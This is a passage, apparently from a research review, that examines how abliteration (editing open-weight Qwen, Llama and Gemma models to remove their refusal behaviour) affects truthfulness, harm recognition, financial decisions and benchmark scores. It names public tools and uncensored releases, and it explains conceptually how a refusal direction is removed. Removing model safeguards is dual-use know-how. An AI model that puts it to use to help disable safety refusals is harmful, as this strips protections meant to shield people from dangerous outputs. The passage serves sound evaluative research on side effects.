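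That approach cannot separate the effect of Qwen from the effect of huihui-ai's editing, because the study has only one release from each family. VanderWeele and Hernan's formula for comparing particular versions uses outcomes among similar patients, so it needs data on each version within each group. With one editor per family, most combinations of editor and family have no data. No statistical adjustment can supply it, and using more prompts would only measure the same four checkpoints more precisely.

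Another option is to treat each version as a separate experimental condition. The finding is then that huihui-ai's second release of Qwen2.5 7B recognised harm in its own answers less reliably than mlabonne's release of Llama 3.1 8B. This is narrower than a claim about architectures, but the experiment supports it without any assumption about how the editors modified the models.

### The case for a family difference

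Chacón Menke and Tan may still be right that the parent models matter. They themselves raised the possibility that the edit was to blame, but there is some evidence against that.

The two Llama-based releases both improved greatly under self-critique, even though different people had edited them. This is only weak evidence that the choice of editor doesn't greatly affect harm recognition, because two editors can both work carefully, or follow the same guide, while a third does damage. The two parent models also differ, since DeepSeek had trained one of them further in reasoning. The comparison shows that two edits left Llama-based models able to correct themselves, but not what huihui-ai's edit would have done to them.

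Studies that used one method on many parents provide better evidence. Fafuła compared two families modified by the same editor and found that the models' expressed confidence moved in opposite directions. Arditi and colleagues applied their own edit to 13 models, and benchmark scores stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the originals for all but Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. This suggests that some parents are more easily disturbed than others. It does not suggest that the whole Qwen family is easily disturbed, because the much larger Qwen 72B changed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The Qwen models tested were also from an earlier generation than Qwen2.5.

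Young's 2025 experiment is the closest match to the self-critique study. It used one tool to edit the same two parent models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Young then measured the first-token KL divergence between each edited model and its parent on 100 harmless prompts. It was 1.646 for Qwen and 0.056 for Llama, so by this measure the edit disturbed Qwen about 29 times as much. If huihui-ai's procedure had a similar effect, it would not be surprising for the Qwen release to lose abilities that the Llama release kept.

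However, Qwen2.5 7B does not have to change that much. Young's 2026 experiment edited the same Qwen checkpoint by five methods, using a newer version of the tool. The selection rule rejected any candidate with a divergence above 0.1, and all five methods produced one that passed. The large shift in the earlier experiment therefore resulted from that particular edit, and a different search produced much gentler ones. This looks more like an interaction between model family and edit than a pure family effect. Qwen2.5 7B may be easier to damage than Llama 3.1 8B, with the amount of damage depending on the edit.

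A small experiment could narrow this down for the release that Chacón Menke and Tan used. A researcher would use the same prompt to have the official Qwen2.5 7B Instruct criticise the harmful answers that the modified Qwen model wrote. The official model would not have to write anything harmful itself, so its tendency to refuse would matter less. If it also missed the harm, the weakness was probably present before the edit. If it identified harm that the modified version had missed, the edit or the packaging would be the likely cause. Repeating the test on a second, documented edit of the same parent would then show whether other edits cause the same loss.

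## Stock-market decisions before and after modification by one account

Chacón Menke and Tan could not tell whether a model family was weak or an edit had damaged the model, because a different account had modified each family. Fafuła's *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, published in July 2026, avoids part of that problem. It compares a Gemma model and a Qwen model, both modified by the account huihui-ai, with their parent models. After modification, both models made more optimistic predictions about share prices, but their stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. Fafuła attributes this difference to the parent models, which is justified only if huihui-ai edited both in the same way.

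### A task that the models never refused

The parents are Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights to process each token. Fafuła tested the models on 60 companies listed on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, giving 1,080 combinations of stock and week. For each one, a model had to predict whether the share price would rise or fall, state its confidence, explain its reasoning, list the risks and criticise its own decision. The two parents and two modified models each answered every case five times, making 21,600 decisions in total.

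Each case included analysts' briefs and the transcript of a debate about the stock, which a proprietary system had produced beforehand. Fafuła saved this material and gave identical copies to all four models, with one fixed prompt in Polish and the same sampling settings.

Fafuła's task is useful because it triggers no refusals. The two parent models refused none of their 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove, and a consistent difference between a parent and its modified version is an off-target effect. If the task had used harmful requests, the parent would have refused many of them in a few cautious sentences, while the modified model would have answered at length. The modified model would then have looked more talkative and less hesitant only because the edit had worked as intended.

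Weekly share prices are also close to unpredictable, which Fafuła regards as an advantage. If no model can do well through skill, a stable difference between two models is more likely to reflect their inclinations than their abilities.

Even without refusals, the cause of a difference is unclear. A developer could train a model to be cautious about financial forecasts without training it to refuse them, and removing refusal might weaken that caution too. Fafuła rejects this explanation for two reasons. The parent models were not refusing, so there were no refusals to mask bolder answers, and a general loss of inhibition should have raised confidence in both families. The first reason isn't decisive, because caution can soften an answer without blocking it, and the second depends on a very small change in Gemma.

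### What changed

The table shows how each modified model differed from its parent.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen | Confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism (predictions that the price would rise) | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Both exclude zero |
| Length of justification | Longer | Longer | Both exclude zero |
| Uncertainty words in self-criticism | Fewer | Fewer | Both exclude zero |
| Stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 | The two do not overlap |

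Fafuła preregistered the study, recording the predictions and planned analyses in advance so that a pattern found later could not be passed off as a prediction. Optimism is the only preregistered endpoint that Fafuła reports as confirmed, although the released code also analyses two others, labelled P2 and P3. The preregistration listed the length of justifications only as something to report, without predicting a direction, so Fafuła treats that result as exploratory, along with the one on uncertainty words. The models' estimates of the probability that they were wrong, and the time horizon that Gemma gave for its predictions, were too degenerate to use.

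The 21,600 decisions are far from independent, because each model answered the same case five times and all 60 stocks share each week's news and market movements. Fafuła therefore calculated the intervals with a bootstrap clustered by week. This method repeatedly draws 18 weeks at random from the original 18, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference each time. The spread of the results indicates how much the difference depends on which weeks were in the sample.

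The optimism result was consistent from week to week. In each family, the modified model was more optimistic than its parent in 16 of the 18 weeks, and in the other two weeks the models differed by no more than 2.3 points. If a modified model were equally likely to be more or less optimistic than its parent each week, the chance of its being more optimistic in at least 16 of 18 weeks would be less than one in a thousand.

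Share prices rose in most of the weeks, but this cannot explain the gap, since each parent was tested on the same market as its modified version. The gap also appears in rising and falling weeks separately. The modified Gemma model was 13.8 points more optimistic than its parent in rising weeks and 9.0 points more optimistic in falling ones. For Qwen, the figures were 5.9 and 10.3.

The rising market explains why the modified Gemma model's investment results looked better than its parent's. Trading on the modified model's predictions gained 0.57% a week when the market rose and lost 0.61% when it fell, while the parent's returns stayed close to zero in both cases. A model that predicts rises more often will make money in a rising market without any skill, and none of the four models beat buying the shares and holding them.

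Fafuła also considered whether the edits had simply made the models worse. All four returned correctly structured answers every time, and the two Qwen models had identical results on the study's checks of basic capability. General damage would also tend to make answers more erratic, but the differences were consistent from week to week.

The confidence result needs more caution. Qwen's confidence changed more than 13 times as much as Gemma's, so Qwen accounts for almost all of the 0.117 gap between the two changes. The intervals do not overlap, which is good evidence that the changes differ. That alone doesn't establish that they go in opposite directions, because the intervals could also be separate if Qwen's confidence rose and Gemma's stayed the same. Despite its lower confidence, the modified Gemma model switched its prediction no more often than its parent did when Fafuła repeated a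 case.

### How Fafuła checked the files and prompts

Fafuła checked in several steps that the two models in each pair really did run under the same conditions:

1. Fafuła hashed each model's weight files, configuration files, tokenizer and chat template, so that other researchers can confirm that they have the same ones.
2. Fafuła then compared the files within each pair. The weights should differ, because the editor changed them. A difference in the configuration, tokenizer or template could be a rival explanation for the results.
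3. A separate refusal test confirmed that Fafuła had not mislabelled a parent as a modified model or the reverse.
4. Finally, Fafuła checked the text that each model had actually received, by comparing the length of the rendered prompts with the token counts logged during the experiment.

The last step is necessary because two models with different chat templates can receive different text from identical prompt files. For Qwen, the token counts matched in all 1,080 cases. In the first Gemma run, the check exposed a fault in the modified model's template.

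Matching token counts are strong evidence but not proof, since two different texts can contain the same number of tokens. Researchers can compare the full rendered prompts directly if they save them. The hashes also help, because identical templates and tokenizers should turn the same input into the same tokens.

### An outdated template and a mismatched pilot

The modified Gemma release included an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The software gave no warning and the model still made predictions, so a researcher who looked only at the predictions could have mistaken the fault for an effect of abliteration. Fafuła discarded the whole run and repeated it with the parent model's template.

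Editors can change templates separately from weights. On the page for *Huihui-Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-abliterated*, huihui-ai explains that it added a template file from another of its releases, an edit of a different Qwen model. A faulty template may cause no error, and Abliterlitics recommends inspecting the rendered prompt before comparing how models behave. Other packaging faults are easier to notice. In Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a comparison of twelve modified versions of one model, six releases failed to load because their configuration files were broken.

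By replacing the template, Fafuła's second run isolates the effect of the edited weights. Someone who uses the release as supplied also gets the faulty template and may see different behaviour. A study of the edit should use the parent's template for both models, while a study of what users experience should test the release as supplied.

The problem in the pilot study was quantisation. Both models used NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, but different tools had converted them, and two tools can round the same weight differently.

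The pilot's main finding was an "excision of doubt", in which the modified model seemed to have lost its low-confidence answers. Fafuła then repeated the comparison with weights in BF16, the 16-bit format of the official releases, and the modified Gemma model reported slightly less confidence than its parent rather than more. The drop in uncertainty words was the only result in the same direction as the pilot.

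The pilot's predictions were also much less stable, flipping 45% of the time with five repeats of each case, compared with 5–9% in the main study. Fafuła attributes most of this instability to noise from the 4-bit calculations and the complexity of the pilot's prompt. The main study changed both, so it shows that the pilot's finding was unreliable but not how much of it came from quantisation alone.

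### Does one editor mean one method?

Fafuła's central argument is that both models were modified by the same method because huihui-ai modified both. Since confidence changed differently in the two families, Fafuła concludes that the cause must lie in the parent models, whose internal representations respond differently when refusal is removed. But as Fafuła acknowledges, huihui-ai's exact procedure is not fully public, so the two models may have been edited differently.

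There is some evidence that the account used the same method for its Qwen and Gemma edits. Its page for *Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated*, an edit of an earlier relative of the Qwen model that Fafuła tested, refers readers to the same public code as its Ollama page for the Gemma 4 edit. (The account is huihui-ai on the first page and huihui_ai on Ollama.) Neither page gives much more detail, and on the Qwen page the account calls its work a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation".

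However, huihui-ai has changed its procedure at least once. On its page for *Qwen3-14B-abliterated*, the account reports using "a new and faster method" and asks readers to try a second version instead. On its page for *gemma-3-4b-it-abliterated*, it announces new versions of its Gemma 3 edits and asks users to download them again. One account can therefore use several methods, and a familiar release name does not guarantee that the weights are unchanged.

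The two edits in Fafuła's study were also made more than eight months apart, which gave the account's owner time to change the procedure. Hugging Face lists another user's quantised copy of the Qwen release, last updated on 1 August 2025, so the original edit existed by then. The Gemma edit cannot be older than Gemma 4, which Google released in April 2026.

Even the same code might not produce equivalent edits. An editor may have to choose which layers to change and how strongly, and the best choices can differ between models. In the Gemma 4 family, huihui-ai's edit of the 12B model had a KL divergence of 0.843 from its parent and scored 14.3 points lower on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, according to Abliterlitics. For the same account's edit of a smaller model, Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* reports a divergence of 0.027 and a drop of 6.3 points. The two test set-ups were similar but not identical.

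The divergence was about 30 times as large in one case as in the other, although the account and the model family were the same. The edits may have differed, or the two parents may have responded differently to the same edit. Either way, the side effects of editing one Gemma model are a poor guide to those of editing another. Fafuła tested only one parent from each family, so even if the parents caused the reversal, it might not be typical of Gemma and Qwen models.

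Researchers could investigate whether the two models were modified by a common method without help from huihui-ai. The parents and the modified releases are public, so anyone can subtract each parent's weights from those of its modified release and see which layers changed and by how much. If the changes followed very different patterns in the two models, a common method would be less likely. Similar patterns would support Fafuła's assumption but not prove it, since two procedures can change the same layers in different ways.

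Fafuła also proposes a test of the explanation but leaves it to future work. A researcher would identify the refusal direction in each model's activations and a second direction running from caution to optimism, then measure how the two are related. If the refusal direction leans towards caution in one model and towards optimism in the other, removing it could push them in opposite ways. This analysis could use only the official parent models, so its result would not depend on what huihui-ai did.

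### If the two edits were different

Fafuła's findings about the four checkpoints would still be correct even if huihui-ai edited Qwen more heavily than Gemma, because they come from comparing each modified model with its own parent. On this task, each modified model was more optimistic than its parent, wrote longer justifications and used fewer uncertainty words.

The explanation of the confidence reversal would no longer follow. The heavier edit might have raised Qwen's confidence, and might have raised Gemma's too if huihui-ai had used it on Gemma. The 0.117 gap would then combine the effect of the edit with any difference between the parent models, as in the additive model of family and edit effects.

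The results that both families share would be slightly more general if huihui-ai had edited the two parents differently, because a rise in optimism after the same edit to both could be a peculiarity of huihui-ai's method. Fafuła suggests repeating the study with releases by a second editor, such as mlabonne, which would directly test whether the rise is peculiar to that method.

The study has other limits, whether or not the edits matched. Fafuła used one task, one language, one assigned role and one set of sampling settings. The modified models may have become more positive or agreeable in general, with optimism about shares as just one symptom. Testing them on decisions outside finance would help to check this. The study supports Fafuła's warning that an uncensored model can make decisions differently from its parent, but its results can't be used to predict how another modified model will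 differ.

### A similar comparison in software security

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, also compared modified versions of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B with their parents, asking the models to find, classify and repair security flaws in code. The modified Gemma model gave a usable patch in 67.8% of its answers to Java repair tasks, compared with 29.9% for its parent. The modified models were also slightly better at identifying a vulnerable line on the first attempt, succeeding 10.1% of the time in Gemma and 7.0% in Qwen, compared with 9.0% and 4.1% for the parents.

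Li and colleagues describe the study as varying only whether refusal is intact, but caution that it is not "a perfectly isolated causal alignment intervention". They ran quantised copies of all four models and do not report hashing the files or comparing the chat templates. In each pair, they cite one account for the parent and another for the modified version.

According to the modified Gemma model's page, *Gemma 4 31B JANG 4M CRACK GGUF*, the uploader took weights that were already quantised, expanded them to 16 bits and quantised them again. The uploader expected little further loss of quality. The official model was probably quantised only once, so this pair may have the same kind of mismatch as Fafuła's pilot.

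The Java repair results also show why a task without refusals is useful. Li and colleagues gave the parent the same 59 flaws with three different wordings. It produced 32 usable patches with ordinary code-review language, 13 when the prompt mentioned an authorised security review, and 8 with professional security terms. Quantisation is unlikely to explain this drop, because the same file produced all three results. The security language probably made the parent less likely to help. Much of the modified model's advantage may therefore be the intended effect of removing refusal, not an unexpected improvement in its ability to repair code.

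Refusals explain less of the difference in finding vulnerable lines, because both models in each pair gave usable answers at least 97% of the time in an initial test of that task. The later gains in first-attempt accuracy are better candidates for an off-target effect, but they were only 1.1 points in Gemma and 2.9 in Qwen, and mismatched quantisation could plausibly explain differences that small.

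## Repeating a public modification with a known procedure

Fafuła tested modified releases without knowing exactly how the editors had made them, as did Li and colleagues. One solution is to edit the same parent model again with a recorded procedure and test the new version beside the public one. In an online post in June 2026, a researcher did this with Qwen3.5-27B to find out whether a popular release had become less truthful because its editor had been careless. The two versions lost nearly the same amount of truthfulness, and the researcher concluded that careless implementation explained only about 12% of the release's loss. The losses are well measured, but the 12% estimate is much less certain because it depends heavily on which second edit the researcher chose to make.

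### The prediction and the result

*Huihui-Qwen3.5-27B-abliterated*, released by huihui-ai, had more than 200,000 downloads. Its page links to public code and describes the edit as crude, but gives no settings, code version or test results.

The researcher had already found that the release scored only 0.66 points below its parent on MMLU, but that its TruthfulQA scores had fallen much further. TruthfulQA has two multiple-choice scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the one correct answer the highest probability, and MC2 is the total probability it gives to the true answers.

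Arditi and colleagues' own edit of Qwen 72B had lowered its TruthfulQA score by only 1.4 points. The researcher took this as a rough guide to the unavoidable loss, and predicted that careless implementation had caused about 75% of the release's loss. If so, a careful edit should have lowered Qwen3.5-27B's MC2 score by less than 2 points.

To test this, the researcher edited the parent model using Arditi and colleagues' published procedure, adapted to the newer model, and shared the code. The researcher then put the same questions to the parent, the release and the model with the documented edit, using the same software in one session. The whole test took about 21 minutes and cost $1.20.

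| Score | Parent | Public release | Documented edit | Difference between the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 40.27% | 34.52% (−5.75) | 35.25% (−5.02) | 0.73 |
| MC2 | 58.36% | 51.34% (−7.02) | 52.20% (−6.16) | 0.86 |

The release lost 7.02 points on MC2. The documented edit lost 0.86 points less, a 12% reduction, and the researcher attributed the remaining 88% of the loss to abliteration itself. On MC1, the reduction was 13%. A small separate check showed no sign that the documented edit had left more refusal in place, so a weaker edit probably does not explain its slightly smaller loss.

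The prediction clearly failed. It implied a loss of about 1.8 points, and the documented edit lost more than three times that.

### Six questions out of 817

The release's loss is the most reliable of these numbers. It was 6.87 points on MC2 in the researcher's earlier test, which used different software. It was 7.0 points in a comparison of modified Qwen3.5-27B models on the hosting service FriendliAI, even though that test ran all the models at 4-bit precision.

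The difference between the two edits is much less certain. On MC1, the release answered 282 of 817 questions correctly and the documented edit 288, a gap of six. There were probably more than six questions that only one model got right, with some of these differences cancelling out. If there were 40, and the documented edit got 23 of them right, tossing a coin for each question would give a split at least that uneven about 43% of the time. The gap would be significant at the usual 5% level only if there were exactly six such questions and the documented edit got them all right.

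In his own tests of edited models, Young treats differences of one or two points on a single benchmark as noise, and both gaps here are smaller than that. An error of up to one point either way in the 0.86 would put the share due to implementation between about −2% and 26%. That whole range is far below 75%, so the prediction fails even with an error of that size.

The researcher also made only one documented edit, so the variation from one attempt to the next is unknown.

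### What the 88% includes

Even if the 12% were measured perfectly, the other 88% could include damage that removing refusal does not require. The calculation compares two particular edits, so the 88% includes any damage they share. The two edits have a lot in common, because the code that huihui-ai links to uses a simpler procedure related to the one that Arditi and colleagues published. If both procedures share a flaw, the damage it causes is counted as unavoidable.

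FriendliAI's comparison includes two more modified versions of the same parent, made with other tools. The first lost 3.2 points on MC2 and the second lost 8.2. If the first were the baseline instead of the documented edit, 54% of the release's loss would be attributed to implementation. With the second as the baseline, the share would be negative. Abliterlitics' comparison of twelve modified Gemma models also found wide variation between methods, which is some reason to doubt a figure as low as 12%.

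The share may also differ for other parent models. On the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, FriendliAI reports that huihui-ai's release lost 12.65 points on TruthfulQA, while one version by another editor lost 8.0. On the 2B model, however, FriendliAI found that huihui-ai's release kept more of its parent's TruthfulQA score than either alternative.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the researcher drew. Choosing Arditi and colleagues' procedure over a cruder related one would have reduced the drop in the parent model's TruthfulQA score by little or nothing, though another procedure might have reduced it by several points.

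### Why a low KL divergence can miss a loss

People who edit models often measure KL divergence on harmless prompts to check that the model's other behavior hasn't changed. The documented edit produced a low divergence of 0.034, but the model's MC2 score still fell by 6.16 points. A follow-up post in July 2026 offers two explanations.

The first is that the check used the wrong prompts. A KL figure applies only to the text it was measured on, and harmless requests rarely touch on popular misconceptions. An edit can change answers about conspiracy theories while leaving answers about recipes and holiday plans almost the same.

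The second is that a small shift in probability can change an answer. Suppose a model gives a true answer a probability of 0.55 and a false one 0.45, and an edit swaps the two figures. The false answer is now more likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.1 × ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.02. In the earlier example, where "yes" fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the divergence was more than four times as large, but the more likely answer stayed the same. TruthfulQA has many questions where the probabilities are similarly close. In a version with one true and one false answer to each question, the parent chose the true one 49.9% of the time and the documented edit 46.3%.

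This second explanation is plausible but untested, because the follow-up did not measure KL divergence on the TruthfulQA questions. That measurement would show how much of the problem comes from the choice of prompts and how much from close calls.

Averaging can also hide changes on tested prompts. In FriendliAI's comparison, huihui-ai's release had an average KL divergence of 0.065 on 100 harmless prompts. The median was below 0.01 and the maximum was 1.43, so the edit barely affected most prompts but greatly affected at least one. The version that lost 3.2 points on MC2 had almost the same average, 0.063, although the release lost more than twice as many points.

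Young's results suggest that the problem extends beyond Qwen and TruthfulQA. Across 56 modified models, he found almost no rank correlation (−0.03) between KL divergence and the average change on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding. One edited Gemma model lost 21.4 points on average, and 53 on one of the coding tests, even though its divergence was below his limit of 0.1. That limit probably weakened the correlation by narrowing the range of divergences he compared.

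His KL figures covered only the first token of each reply. When he measured how far the models had shifted over whole replies, larger shifts tended to go with larger losses (a correlation of −0.48). Measuring whole replies is therefore better, but it doesn't replace testing the ability in question.

The follow-up also examined what kind of change the documented edit had made. It used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. The probe was right 87.3% of the time on the parent and 86.7% on the edited model, so the information that separates true statements from false ones seems to have survived the edit. The edited model used that information less when answering. However, a probe can detect information that a model never uses, so this is weaker evidence about what the model "knows" than it may seem.

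The loss was larger when the models wrote their own answers. The share of replies containing a falsehood rose from 18.6% in the parent to 30.6% in the documented edit. It also rose in an edited Llama model, from 42.2% to 47.7%, but barely changed in an edited Gemma model. Some of the increase could come from questions to which the parent gave noncommittal answers.

### Comparing an edit with a random change

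Neither post compared the documented edit with a random change of the same size. Altering billions of weights could make a model less truthful regardless of the edit's purpose, and a random change would show how much of the lost truthfulness came merely from disturbing the weights. The small drop in the release's MMLU score suggests that the damage was not general, but it isn't a direct test.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026) included this control. The researchers added a pattern representing a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They suspected that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts, so removing refusal would make it report more of the injections. They removed refusal themselves instead of downloading an abliterated model, so they knew the parent model and exactly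 what they had changed.

Unmodified Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.8% of the trials that contained one and in none of the trials that didn't. After the researchers removed refusal, these figures rose to 63.8% and 7.3%. The false alarm rate matters because a model that reports injections more often will catch more real ones even if it is no better at telling when one is present. An earlier version of Gemma, not yet trained as an assistant, reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate still leaves a large gain from removing refusal, from 10.8 to 56.5 percentage points.

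The researchers then repeated the experiment on Gemma and four other models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler version of the intervention. At the best setting for each model, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate rose by 14.6 points in OLMo 3.1 32B to 58.2 points in Gemma. These peaks overstate the effect because the researchers picked them from many combinations of layer and injection strength. At one fixed strength, the average gain ranged from almost nothing in OLMo to 32.9 points in Gemma. The false-alarm rates are also rough, because each combination had only 10 trials without an injection.

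For the control, the researchers removed a random direction of equal size from the activations. At most settings the models then did no better than the unmodified originals, and sometimes did worse. This makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have produced the gains.

It does not show that refusal is the only direction that matters, or explain why removing it helps. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because most of them have little to do with what the model is computing. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives an example from a different task. Removing the direction associated with a model's false answer changed 22 of 25 outputs and corrected 11 of them. Removing a random direction of equal size changed only 7 and corrected none. Changes of the same size can therefore affect a model's behaviour by very different amounts. Removing the direction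 associated with the true answer, which is meaningful but the wrong one to remove, changed 12 outputs and also corrected none. This result is stronger evidence than the random comparison that the choice of direction mattered.

Removing a random direction as a control can also affect the behaviour being tested. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied whether models can recognise that an earlier reply was not what they had intended. Removing the refusal direction almost eliminated this ability, but in most cases removing a random direction reduced it too. Without the control, the researchers could easily have attributed the whole effect to the refusal direction.

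*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports evidence that does not involve removing a direction. The researchers trained the same five models to prefer answers that affirm having internal states, or something functionally similar, over answers that deny it. This generally improved detection while keeping false alarms close to zero. Training the models to sound more emotional mostly produced false alarms, and training them to sound more tentative had no effect. Two different interventions therefore point to learned denial as the obstacle, which is more convincing than either result alone. Most of the paper's other experiments used Gemma 3 27B, the model with the largest gains, so the effect may be weaker in other models.

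A random edit would be easy to add to the Qwen experiment. If it barely lowered the parent's TruthfulQA score, the loss in that experiment would probably be specific to removing refusal. If it lowered the score by several points, much of the 88% would be a general effect of altering the weights.

### What a replica can settle about the original

The documented Qwen edit followed a careful procedure and still lowered this parent's MC2 score by about six points, so the seven-point loss in huihui-ai's release could have occurred without carelessness. But the similar losses don't show that the two edits were similar, because different changes to a model can lower the same score by the same amount. The researcher inferred the release's procedure from the code linked on its page and didn't check whether that code had produced the published weights.

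A closer test would be to run the linked code on the same parent and compare the resulting weights with the release's. If they were almost identical, the researcher would have good evidence of how huihui-ai had edited the model, even without the account's records. FriendliAI's comparison suggests that such a test could distinguish many edits. FriendliAI measured how similar the directions of different editors' changes to the same weights were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On the 27B model, huihui-ai's changes had a typical similarity of 0.16 to those in one of the two other versions and 0.44 to those in the second.

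On the 9B model, however, huihui-ai's changes had a similarity of almost exactly 1 to those in a version made with another tool. A match is therefore better evidence of which edit was made than of which tool made it. Knowing the edit is enough for most purposes, since the weights determine how a model behaves.

A failed replication is weak evidence that an editor misdescribed a release. The editor may have used different settings or example prompts, or kept the best of several attempts. Young twice tried to reproduce the result reported for one public release, using the same method and default settings, and fell far short both times. When he rebuilt four of his own models from saved settings on a different GPU, their refusal counts changed by 5 to 9 prompts out of 100, compared with at most 2 for those he rebuilt on the original machine.

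A replica is most useful for explaining why a public release behaves as it does. A researcher studying what people get when they download huihui-ai's model needs only the release itself. A researcher studying what removing refusal does to a model can ignore public releases and make several documented edits, with random changes for comparison.

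## Twelve modified versions of one Gemma model

The researcher who repeated the Qwen edit compared two related procedures and attributed only 12% of the lost truthfulness to careless implementation. Two procedures are too few to show how much modified releases of one model can differ. In August 2026 Abliterlitics, a hobbyist project that tests modified models, published results for twelve versions of Google's Gemma 4 12B. Ten are full edits of the weights and two are adapters. Among the nine full edits whose method the evaluator could name, losses on MMLU-Pro ranged from zero to 10.8 points. The tenth, made with an undisclosed method, lost 22.4 points.

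### One parent, one test set-up

Abliterlitics ran the parent and all twelve versions on one consumer graphics card, with the same software and 16-bit precision. It ran 13 benchmarks on each model and separately measured each version's KL divergence from the parent on 100 harmless prompts, so each version forms a matched pair with the parent. Where a release failed to load, Abliterlitics copied in the parent's configuration files or renamed blocks of weights, but did not change the weights' values. The results therefore describe the edited weights, and the release as downloaded may behave differently.

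The testing added little noise. When Abliterlitics reran the multiple-choice tests on the two adapters, the scores changed by at most 0.51 points. In its earlier comparison of 23 releases of a smaller Gemma 4 model, Abliterlitics accidentally tested identical weights twice because two accounts had published them under different names. The two sets of scores differed by about one point on a test of science questions and by no more than 0.45 points on the other twelve benchmarks.

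The sample is a weaker point. The evaluator chose releases that were popular and recent, so obscure ones are missing. Popularity is no sign of quality either. The most downloaded of the 23 smaller models, with 796,331 downloads, was also one of the most heavily damaged, losing 20.9 points on arithmetic. (Abliterlitics calls it 36 times as popular as the runner-up, but its own counts give about 14, the kind of slip that a one-person project can easily make.)

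### How far the side effects spread

The table gives the change from the parent's score in percentage points. BBH tests hard reasoning, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and HellaSwag tests everyday common sense.

| Benchmark | Parent | Nine edits with a named method | Their median | Undisclosed method | Two adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
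| MMLU-Pro | 50.0% | 0.0 to −10.8 | −2.0 | −22.4 | −0.1, −1.8 |
| TruthfulQA (MC2) | 62.2% | −2.0 to −14.3 | −5.1 | −17.2 | −1.6, −3.6 |
| BBH | 72.9% | +0.1 to −3.9 | −1.5 | −22.2 | +0.1, 0.0 |
| IFEval | 88.5% | +1.3 to −5.4 | +0.4 | −11.3 | +1.1, 0.0 |
| GPQA | 38.9% | +0.5 to −8.1 | −0.5 | −6.1 | −1.5, +2.5 |
| HellaSwag | 58.6% | +1.2 to −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.9, +1.5 |

All twelve versions lost truthfulness. Among the nine named edits, the worst lost seven times as much as the best, so the choice of release matters a great deal, at least for this parent model.

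The size of an edit is a poor guide to its side effects. A model stores its weights in blocks called tensors, and Gemma 4 12B has 666 of them. The huihui-ai release changed only 12 but lost 5.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 14.3 on TruthfulQA. Another editor's release changed 329 and lost 4.9 points on MMLU-Pro and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. A third editor's release changed 58 and lost 3.1 points on TruthfulQA and none on MMLU-Pro.

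A model card that names only the tool also leaves a wide range of outcomes possible. Four of the nine editors used Heretic, a public tool, or built on it, and their MMLU-Pro changes ranged from −0.2 to −6.2. On Snarks, a part of BBH that tests whether a model can recognise sarcasm, one of those four releases lost 0.6 points (one question out of 178) and another lost 16.9 (thirty questions). The editors may have used different settings or versions of the tool. Abliterlitics mentions that another of the nine releases was made with an outdated version of its tool, and expects newer versions to do better.

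Each release is also one attempt by one editor, so the table shows the spread between releases rather than between methods. Young's experiments suggest that both the method and the attempt contribute. In the December 2025 study, the drop in one parent model's arithmetic performance depended heavily on the tool. In the November 2026 study, a different method, a second run or different test prompts could change the conclusion. The average capability change across the later study's 42 main edits ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points, under a limit on KL divergence that public editors don't have to follow.

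### The release with an undisclosed method

The account OpenYourMind made the tenth edit with a private method. Its MMLU-Pro loss was more than twice the largest among the other nine, and its BBH loss was more than five times the largest. But its losses on GPQA and HellaSwag were within the range of the named methods, so testing only those two benchmarks would have shown nothing unusual.

The weights show that OpenYourMind's edit was of a different kind. It changed 620 of the 666 tensors, in all 48 layers, while none of the other nine edits changed more than 329. In five of those nine, the change to each tensor follows essentially one direction, as expected from an edit that removes a single refusal direction. OpenYourMind's changes lack this structure, and Abliterlitics describes them as resembling retraining. The average tensor changed by about 0.8%, the lowest figure of the ten, so OpenYourMind's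 many small changes seem to have done more harm than the fewer, larger changes in the other models.

According to Abliterlitics, the editor says the method is meant for larger models and that this 12B conversion was a test. Abliterlitics takes its results as support for that statement, but the comparison includes no larger model edited in the same way, so the results show only that the conversion went badly at 12B.

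Researchers have good reason to doubt that an undocumented release's side effects fall within the range of the documented ones. Editors who name their method have mostly used public tools, and some of these, including Heretic, limit the damage by searching for settings that keep the KL divergence low. A private method may have no such safeguard. Nondisclosure may also be linked to other factors that affect quality. For example, an editor testing an unfinished method has less to document and may publish a result that someone else would have discarded.

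Even without these differences, the worst of the nine examples would be a poor limit on how badly another release could perform. If documented and undocumented releases came from one population, a tenth release would still be worse than all nine about one time in ten on any given benchmark, so an interval built from the nine has to extend beyond the worst of them. But a single bad release does not show that undisclosed methods are usually worse, since another private method might do no harm.

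A researcher who has the file can avoid the guesswork by testing it. On the 100 harmless prompts, OpenYourMind's release had a KL divergence of 2.279, the highest of the twelve and 2.7 times the next highest. Someone who relies on a copy may not know there is a reason to test it. The Hugging Face page *gemma4 12b it oym* hosts another account's quantised copies of this release. It links to the original but does not repeat the warning that the conversion was a test.

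### Did every editor start from the same parent?

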